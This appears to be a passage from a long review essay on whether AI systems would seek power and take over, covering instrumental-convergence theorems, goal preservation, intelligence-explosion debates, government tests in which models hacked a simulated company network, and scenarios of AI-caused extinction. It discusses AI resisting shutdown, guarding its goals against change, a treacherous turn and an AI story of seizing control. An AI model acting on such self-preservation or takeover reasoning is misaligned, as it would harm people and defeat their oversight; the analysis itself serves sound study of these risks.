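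Reasoning did not always help the people affected, however. In another set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were more likely to follow the rule when they reasoned before acting.

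## Whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power

Even a machine with unknown goals might be predictable in some ways. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system would probably pursue most of the instrumental goals that Bostrom later listed, such as survival and acquiring resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to survive because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

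Most of the things on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists are forms of power or ways to get it, though neither used the word "power" much. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) observes that money, information and better thinking all help an agent achieve its goals, and that a dead agent has no power to pursue them. Carlsmith relies on this idea to support his premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking.

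### Wanting power and wanting to rule the world

Bostrom reasoned that because certain things would help many agents, many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks Bostrom infers too quickly from what would be useful to what agents will do, and that the takeover argument requires an even stronger claim. He distinguishes three claims, which are roughly as follows when applied to power.

- Goal realisation: power would make a wide range of agents more likely to achieve their final goals.
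- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity and be an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing something has downsides. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail.

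Someone could reply that getting rich would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides would be small is assuming something about the machine's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because the chance of failure also depends on the agent's abilities. Whether an hour of work is a downside depends on what the agent wants, but a superintelligence would presumably fail less often than a human.

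Wanting some power is also very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An agent would engage in catastrophic goal pursuit only if it cared far too little about humanity losing power, or valued something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that loss.

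### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Most of their theorems build on a model that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In the model, which Thorstad explains in detail, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. A reward function sets these rewards and so describes what the agent wants. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

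Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it always acted optimally, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E stands for the average. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because power concerns what an agent can do next, not the reward for its present state. The multiplier at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

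Their example is a small map on which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, which leaves it in the same state forever. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two other spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of the two, so if it prefers the other, it has to keep leaving that spot and coming back.

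A simple example, comparing each room with shutdown separately, shows how the measure works. Suppose that rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random to the shutdown state and the room's two spots, and that the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to arrange the rewards.

| Destination | Power | Arrangements in which it beats shutdown | Arrangements in which shutdown beats it |
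|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2 | – | – |
| Left room | 2.33 | 3 (and 1 tie) | 2 |
| Right room | 2.67 | 4 | 2 |

Shutdown has a power of 2 because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there, which is 2 on average. In the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two rewards.

The table also illustrates what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They take any probabilities the agent might give to a finite number of reward functions and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. One state has more power than another for "most" reward functions if it has more power in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other does. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since it allows an even split.

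Turner and colleagues proved that one state has at least as much power, in this sense, as another if the futures available from it include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from the other. They also proved that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice, provided the agent has no other way of reaching the places concerned. On the map, going right therefore tends to be at least as good as going left, and going left at least as good as shutting down. They concluded that agents of this kind would, if able, generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

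### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that a result about shutdown supports a different part of the takeover argument. It helps to answer the claim that people could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an AI would try. The conjecture about resources would be more relevant, but "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve whatever one wants, and an agent might want that kind of power to save the whales. The shutdown result would be more relevant if an agent thought it could avoid shutdown only by disempowering humanity. Some agents might think so, but the theorem does not show how many.

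His next objection is that the danger may be easy to remove. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave the network. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over both rooms, so an AI that would resist being shut down could apparently be persuaded to enter Dreamland instead.

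Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but they would then also have described an easy solution to the problem. They could instead say that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland similarly because it would see that they are much alike. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that answer. However, if an agent would treat a thousand sheep-counting states much like a single shutdown state, then we learn little from counting states about whether it would resist shutdown.

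Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values does not predict what it will do. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two spots in the left-hand room 2 each and the two in the right-hand room 1 each. It will shut down. It would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, but it acts on the values it has. The theorem would be worrying if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values, which Thorstad doubts. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

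This last objection is hard to answer within Turner's model, which does not include training. The strong reading of the orthogonality thesis has the same problem. People who worry about goal misgeneralisation do not need to count reward functions, but they would have to show that the goals produced by training give an AI reason to seek power.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow, because they assume that an agent adds up rewards from one moment to the next. He tries to find what is right about instrumental convergence using a more general model. In this model, an agent makes a series of choices, interspersed with chance events, and ends up with one of several outcomes. He calls a set of probabilities for these outcomes a lottery. Roughly, an agent is more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

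Since nobody knows what a future AI will want, Tarsney considers a random agent. It maximises expected utility, meaning that it multiplies the value it places on each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. It picks at random if there is a tie. The values themselves come from a random process that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping the values of two outcomes never makes a set of values more or less probable, so the process does not favour any outcome.
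- Regularity: the process does not rule out any range of possible values.
- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly cares which outcome it gets.

Suppose a town will build a library, a swimming pool or a car park on an empty site. An agent with no influence over the decision assigns each a probability of one third. It can stay as it is or move to a position with more influence.

In one such position, the agent can make the library as likely as it wants, up to certainty, or leave the decision alone. This is an example of what Tarsney calls inclusion, because the agent keeps the lottery it had before and gains some new ones. An agent that likes the library better than the average of the three buildings will want this power. One that doesn't will neither gain nor lose from having it, and will choose between the positions at random. If these two kinds of agent are equally common, an agent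 picked at random has a 75 per cent chance of choosing the more powerful position.

In another position, the agent can raise the probability of any one building to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. Tarsney calls this interiority, because the new range of lotteries extends beyond the old one in every direction. An agent that wants only the library has a 40 per cent chance of getting it instead of 33, and one that wants only to avoid the car park has a 70 per cent chance instead of 67. Every agent that cares at all about what the town builds will choose this position.

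Such agents would also take risks to gain power, though some would risk much more than others. The agent that wants the library would accept up to a one in six chance of ruling the library out, in return for the extra influence it would have if it succeeds, while the agent that dislikes the car park would accept only about a one in twenty-one chance of making the car park certain.

Tarsney extends these ideas by ignoring which outcomes an agent can influence, so that power over the library counts the same as equal power over the pool. In his first four propositions, he states how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions under each definition of power.

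| What the more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more (inclusion) | More likely than not to choose it |
| More in every direction (interiority) | Almost certain to choose it |
| Inclusion after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as not |
| Interiority after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

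Relabelling weakens the result for inclusion because extra options may be useful only to agents that would have chosen the position anyway. Suppose one position gives the library, the pool and the car park probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), in the same order. If we treat the library and the pool as interchangeable, the second position includes the first position's option and adds another. But agents that prefer the library will still choose the first position, and agents that prefer the pool would choose the second even without the extra option, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

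These propositions support several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, and I. J. Good proved that such information never makes an agent that maximises expected utility worse off. Extra money or computing power could improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so agents will rarely choose between positions that inclusion or interiority can rank.

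### Why many positions cannot be ranked

Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will do. The three possible buildings for the town's empty site can illustrate the two positions in his proof. In the first, the agent can veto one building, leaving the other two with a 50 per cent chance each. In the second, it can raise one building's chance to 60 per cent, leaving the other two with 20 per cent each. The table shows each position's expected utility for two kinds of agent, with a good outcome worth 1 and a bad one worth 0.

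| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: happy with any building except one | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: wants one building only | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent should choose the veto and the second should choose the boost. Someone who knows only that the agent is random cannot say which choice is more likely, because that depends on whether the process that creates agents makes them easy or hard to please. Any definition of power must therefore either leave some positions unranked or sometimes fail to predict what agents will choose.

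The problem mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because either agent could then get the outcome it most prefers. Absolute power is unlikely in reality, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining almost complete control. It is much less informative about systems with many rivals, where even the strongest has no hope of such control and trying to get it would be dangerous. Tarsney's result fits Bostrom's single dominant superintelligence better than Carlsmith's many competing systems.

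Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. Suppose several friends are ordering a pizza, and they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way cannot all have this kind of power. A power-seeking AI is therefore more likely to disempower people if its goals conflict with theirs.

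### Gallow's three biases

Gallow asks a similar question about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with randomly chosen desires, and reaches a less worrying answer. One difference is that he lets Sia care about what she does as well as what results from it. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity into computer parts.

Gallow assumes that every possible future is equally likely to satisfy Sia, that her satisfaction with each is as likely to be above average as below it, and that knowing how much she likes one future doesn't help predict how much she would like another. On these assumptions, if she makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. But he finds three biases in more complicated choices.

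Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different futures, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is usually close to average. An action whose result is certain is more likely to be very good or very bad, and so more likely to be the best one available. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has three possible actions, and the probabilities of Sia choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

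She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she will later choose between tea and coffee, and a change to her desires would make her choose coffee. If she now prefers tea, she has a reason to refuse the change, whereas if she already prefers coffee, it makes no difference.

The remaining bias is towards actions that leave Sia more choices later. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes a game in which each day she can either wait or take that day's prize, which ends the game. If there are ten prizes and she must take one, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. If she sticks to whichever plan she likes best, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will wait on the first day.

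Gallow calls Sia biased towards an action if she is more likely to choose it than she would be if every option had an equal chance, even if she is still very unlikely to choose it. He finds no bias towards survival, better technology, resources or greater intelligence. A bias towards leaving less to chance might count against survival, because a novel and disruptive machine could make the future more predictable by destroying itself. A bias towards having more choices is also different from a bias towards power. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that an AI that disempowered humanity might lose options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

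Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one future is independent of how much Sia likes any other, which is doubtful. An agent that loves a future with a million paperclips will probably also love one with a million and one. Real goals usually favour groups of similar futures, and an agent with such a goal would have more use for resources that help to bring about any of them. On the other hand, Tarsney's main results assume that an agent does not care how it reaches an outcome, and many agents do. He accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it never does so. But he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it equally likely to enjoy seeking power for its own sake, so power-seeking might still be more likely than not. That seems reasonable for random agents, but developers are trying to make their systems dislike seeking power.

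### What it means to promote a goal

The claim that resources promote nearly every goal depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers the natural answer that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is hard to decide what to compare the action with. Suppose we compare it with doing nothing, and Artie will get a job only if he does not contact the employer again. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would.

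Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to particular alternatives. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he has to choose between the two. Similarly, almost any agent would do better to seek vast resources than to seek none, but it will rarely have only those options. People could ensure that every AI has a third option by guaranteeing it a moderate income.

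The worrying claim is that almost any agent would do better to seek vast resources than moderate ones. Sharadin says this is false for a great many goals. Someone with a dollar can buy a stick of gum as easily as someone with a million, and a fortune would hinder a person whose goal is to be middle-class. He reaches the same conclusion using a different account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. An extra dollar does not bring a millionaire any closer to buying gum.

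Bostrom could reply that even an agent with an easy goal might want more resources to make sure it had succeeded, like the machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. But in Sharadin's example, he wants to buy the gum right now, which leaves no time to gather resources first. In a similar example from Gallow, Sia only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

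Bostrom's examples tend to be open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that having resources is different from trying to get them. He would like to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, since a more ambitious attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways.

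Sharadin's argument about the drawbacks of pursuing resources is convincing for an agent about as capable as its rivals, but less so for one that could easily defeat them. His point about the range of possible goals is a good reply to Bostrom's general thesis, but companies do not choose goals at random. A company might well ask an AI system to make as much money as it can, and it has little reason to build a superintelligence for a goal as modest as buying gum. Open-ended goals could therefore be much more common among real AI systems than among possible ones.

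### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an AI to resist changes to its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on Monday, loses interest overnight and makes none on Tuesday. It made paperclips for as long as it wanted them, so it never failed to pursue a goal it had. The claim that it should have kept wanting paperclips is a judgement about which ends to have, while the instrumental convergence thesis is only about choosing suitable means.

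A commenter in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* calls this a debate over words. Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would presumably have refused a drug that would make him a murderer. The commenter thinks the AI systems to fear are those that care in the same way about something incompatible with human values, whether or not philosophers call that a goal. Another reply to the paper suggests that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

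If an agent plans on Monday to make paperclips on Tuesday, losing interest overnight would spoil the plan, so it has a reason to prevent that while it still cares. This holds even if the three philosophers are right that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Gallow's example of tea and coffee works the same way. An AI that cared only about what it was doing at the moment would have no such reason to preserve its goals.

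### How much an agent would risk for power

Gallow thinks nobody can show that AI systems will be dangerously power-seeking without making substantial assumptions about what those systems are like, and Thorstad thinks his own objections support this view. Tarsney thinks it is partly true that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. These positions are compatible. Agents that care mainly about outcomes have some tendency to seek power, but it may be far too weak to make them attempt a takeover.

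The strength of this tendency depends on how much of what it wants an agent can expect to get without taking over. Suppose that a successful takeover would satisfy the agent completely, for a value of 1, that a failed attempt would be worth 0, and that leaving people in charge has an expected value of *u*. If the agent cares only about these outcomes, it should attempt a takeover when its chance of success, *q*, is greater than *u*. An agent that could get 90 per cent of what it wants by working peacefully would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success. One that wanted as many paperclips as the universe could hold might expect to get almost none of them peacefully, so even a 1 per cent chance could be enough.

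An agent that cared about the people it would harm, or disliked seizing power, would need better odds of success before trying, or might never try. A deadline too short for a takeover would have a similar effect. Developers can influence all of these through training, but they cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. Power-seeking need not be universal to matter. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

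A power-seeking agent's chance of success depends on its abilities and on what people do to stop it. An agent that expected to lose could wait until it was stronger, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. This possibility makes it harder to interpret experiments on whether current models resist shutdown.

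## Whether an AI could gain the means to take over

An AI that wanted power would still have to be able to take it. In Bostrom's version of the argument, this ability comes from an intelligence explosion, which could give one system a decisive strategic advantage. Critics doubt that a machine's intelligence could grow so fast, and some doubt that even a very intelligent machine could use its intelligence to take control of the world.

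### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and humans would soon be far behind.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) turned this into an argument with three premises. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine about as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

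1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers adds the words "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning that it holds unless something gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him present the argument and complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++.

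The third premise matters most for an explosion. Prinz (2012) explains that Chalmers supports it with a simple induction, on which we can expect machines that reach any given level of intelligence to reach a slightly higher one eventually. But endless improvement need not add up to a large gain. Suppose each generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so that one generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the next is 9 per cent better, the next 8.1 per cent, and so on. Every generation improves on its predecessor, but none reaches three times the ability of the first machine.

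Chalmers therefore also needs his "proportionality thesis", the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, they will have more than a thousand times the original ability after 73 generations.

Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

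rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement also adds to the optimisation power behind the next one.

Suppose an AI does all the work, its effort rises in proportion to its ability, and its ability first doubles in 12 months. The second doubling requires twice as large a gain, but the AI can also put in twice the effort, so the time it takes depends on how resistance has changed. For simplicity, effort and resistance in the table change only at the end of each doubling.

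| Ability rises | If resistance halves each time | If resistance stays the same | If resistance doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| from 2 to 4 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| from 4 to 8 | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| from 8 to 16 | 1.5 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| from 16 to 32 | 0.75 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| Total | just under 2 years | 5 years | 31 years |

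Suppose an AI doubles its capability in a year. If resistance to further improvement halves after each doubling, even an endless series of doublings fits into two years. If resistance stays constant, the AI keeps doubling every year. If resistance doubles each time, the AI gains the same amount every year, which is a shrinking fraction of what it already has. Growth during the first year looks the same in all three cases.

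### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In Bostrom's illustration of an intelligence explosion, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such an explosion requires that resistance to further improvement fall, while the historical evidence suggests that it rises.

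Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Many things grow fast for a while and then level off. A famous 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

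One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves and not from the people working on them.

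Computer chips are another example. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bostrom assumed that the effort behind this trend had been roughly constant, and used it to support his claim that resistance falls. According to economic research that Thorstad cites, the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so resistance was increasing.

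Better chips don't make computers proportionately more intelligent. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

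Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process enormously but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad also objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

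These are good reasons to doubt that machines will get as far ahead of us as we are of mice in a single uninterrupted burst, but weaker reasons to doubt a shorter burst. A tenfold speed-up would let researchers make ten years' progress in one year, and a developer with that advantage could get far ahead. Progress can also stay fast as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows quickly enough. Chip manufacturers kept up their progress by hiring more engineers and spending more money. A company with an AI that was good at research could run more copies of it, until it ran out of computers.

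### What AI could do by December 2026

AI companies now use their own models to write code and help with research, so some of the feedback that Good described already exists. In Bostrom's terms, AI supplies part of the optimisation power. We cannot infer from this whether resistance to improvement is falling, or how much of the work must still wait for experiments on scarce chips.

Measurements of performance are more helpful. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that defenders of an explosion had offered no plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now has one for hacking. It takes the tasks that AI can complete on its own with 80 per cent reliability and estimates how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated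 in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which would make the tasks nearly six times as long after a year. Newer models then exceeded that trend.

This partly meets Thorstad's challenge, though the length of a hacking task is not the same as general intelligence. Companies were also spending much more on computing during these years, so progress could have been fast even if resistance was rising.

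AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested models on Zero Energy, a much harder network that took five months to build and had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had succeeded.

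| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models were told to gain control of the computers in the fictional company's research division, but not how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. An AI would need the same skills to do AI research, though testing an idea can take longer there than in hacking because it may require a long training run.

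The test's most important limitation as evidence about takeover is that no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The network had automatic protection but no security staff. A mistake in its configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said that the results did not prove that AI could break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

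AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This matters a great deal for the risk of criminals using the public versions, but it may matter less for takeover. A system pursuing its own goals might not refuse to carry out its own plan, though outside monitoring could still catch it.

Other tests used real software and hardware. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges at four levels of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that the model solved 39 per cent of those at the second-highest level, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model can meet this threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

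### From ability to power

The ability to break into a network falls far short of the ability to take over the world. Intelligence brings power only when combined with things such as money, equipment, time and willing helpers. A prisoner much cleverer than the guards may still be unable to escape. Humans took thousands of years to gain power over other animals, and this depended on huge numbers of people building on one another's discoveries.

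However, if cooperation and accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, machines might become powerful without being superintelligent. Some people hope for a technical plateau, in which AI never becomes capable enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that systems of roughly human intelligence could be capable enough.

This reply also avoids a puzzle about what "superintelligence" means. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, creativity and many other abilities, which may not add up to a single quantity. If they don't, it may be meaningless to call a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. It still makes sense to talk about a machine that has the same thoughts as a person a thousand times faster, or about a million machines working at once.

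Each run of the Zero Energy test by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. No organisation could hire and train 6,000 human experts for that amount. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they run in data centres that people own and can disconnect. A large population of human-level systems would be harder to resist if it already did most of the work in companies, armies and governments, because it would not have to seize the equipment it needed.

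Thorstad praises arguments that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, including Carlsmith's, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. Slower progress makes it less likely that one system will dominate. If AI's abilities are fairly ordinary, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, proponents must show how they could lead to an existential catastrophe rather than just a financial crisis or a misfired weapon. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet done this in enough detail. He adds that if the danger is far off, it may be better to leave some of the work to later generations, who will know more and have more money. The progress of 2026 makes this last point less persuasive.

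### What extinction would require

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could bring about the most extreme outcome, human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their starting hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for any scenario to show conclusively that AI could wipe them out. They then looked for ways AI might do so using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

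They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, some people would probably survive and could eventually restore the population. They considered engineered pandemics a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought that engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, such as the poles, but deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

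Vermeer's team decided that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support

He concludes that causing extinction would be extremely hard, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development because people highly value its benefits.

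The Zero Energy result is some evidence about the second requirement, since hacking is one way to gain control of physical systems. It has little bearing on the fourth, because AI systems could manage without people only if they had machines that could mine metals, make chips and repair power stations. An AI that killed the people who did this work before it could replace them would soon stop running.

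People could also lose control permanently and survive, so the takeover argument does not have to show that an AI could cause extinction. An AI that already had control would no longer need to hide or hurry, which would remove two of the greatest difficulties in the RAND scenarios.

The requirement that an AI aim at extinction is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the threats they studied. But Bostrom's paperclip machine would kill people only as a side effect of its work, much as humans have driven other species extinct by clearing forests for farmland.

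### Who would intend to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses five categories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. One category is extinction that nobody intends. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is the mathematician whose departure from research Gowers described. "Omnicidal" in the title refers to killing all or almost all humans, so it covers some disasters from which the RAND team would expect humanity to recover.

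Critch and Tsimerman classify such events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who had that intent. Intending to kill some people counts, even if nobody wanted everyone to die. They illustrate each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate both the economy and the electorate. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, and people starve. |
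| States | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and small violations escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a biological weapon. |
| Individuals | A group that wants humanity to end uses simulated worlds to rehearse a coordinated attack. |
| AI systems | An AI that runs social media worries about being shut down and obtains a more general AI. Together they take over, and they later use the surviving humans as raw material. |

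These categories cover every possible event of this kind by definition, so their completeness is not evidence that any of the events is likely. Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first category that fits, so the categories don't overlap. They present the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

Only the last story requires an AI that intends to kill. In the first, robots never have to defeat humanity as a whole, because people give jobs, rights and political power to robots that seem useful and likeable. By the time people protest, they are a minority with little influence. An AI's ability to outwit people who resist it therefore matters much less in some of these futures than in Bostrom's.

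All five stories depend on many things going wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole sequence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm starts and spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why no survivors recover. In the story about solar panels, the robots' economic success helps explain why the farms disappear, but not why people, while still most of the electorate, would give robots the vote without first protecting their own food supply.

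## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

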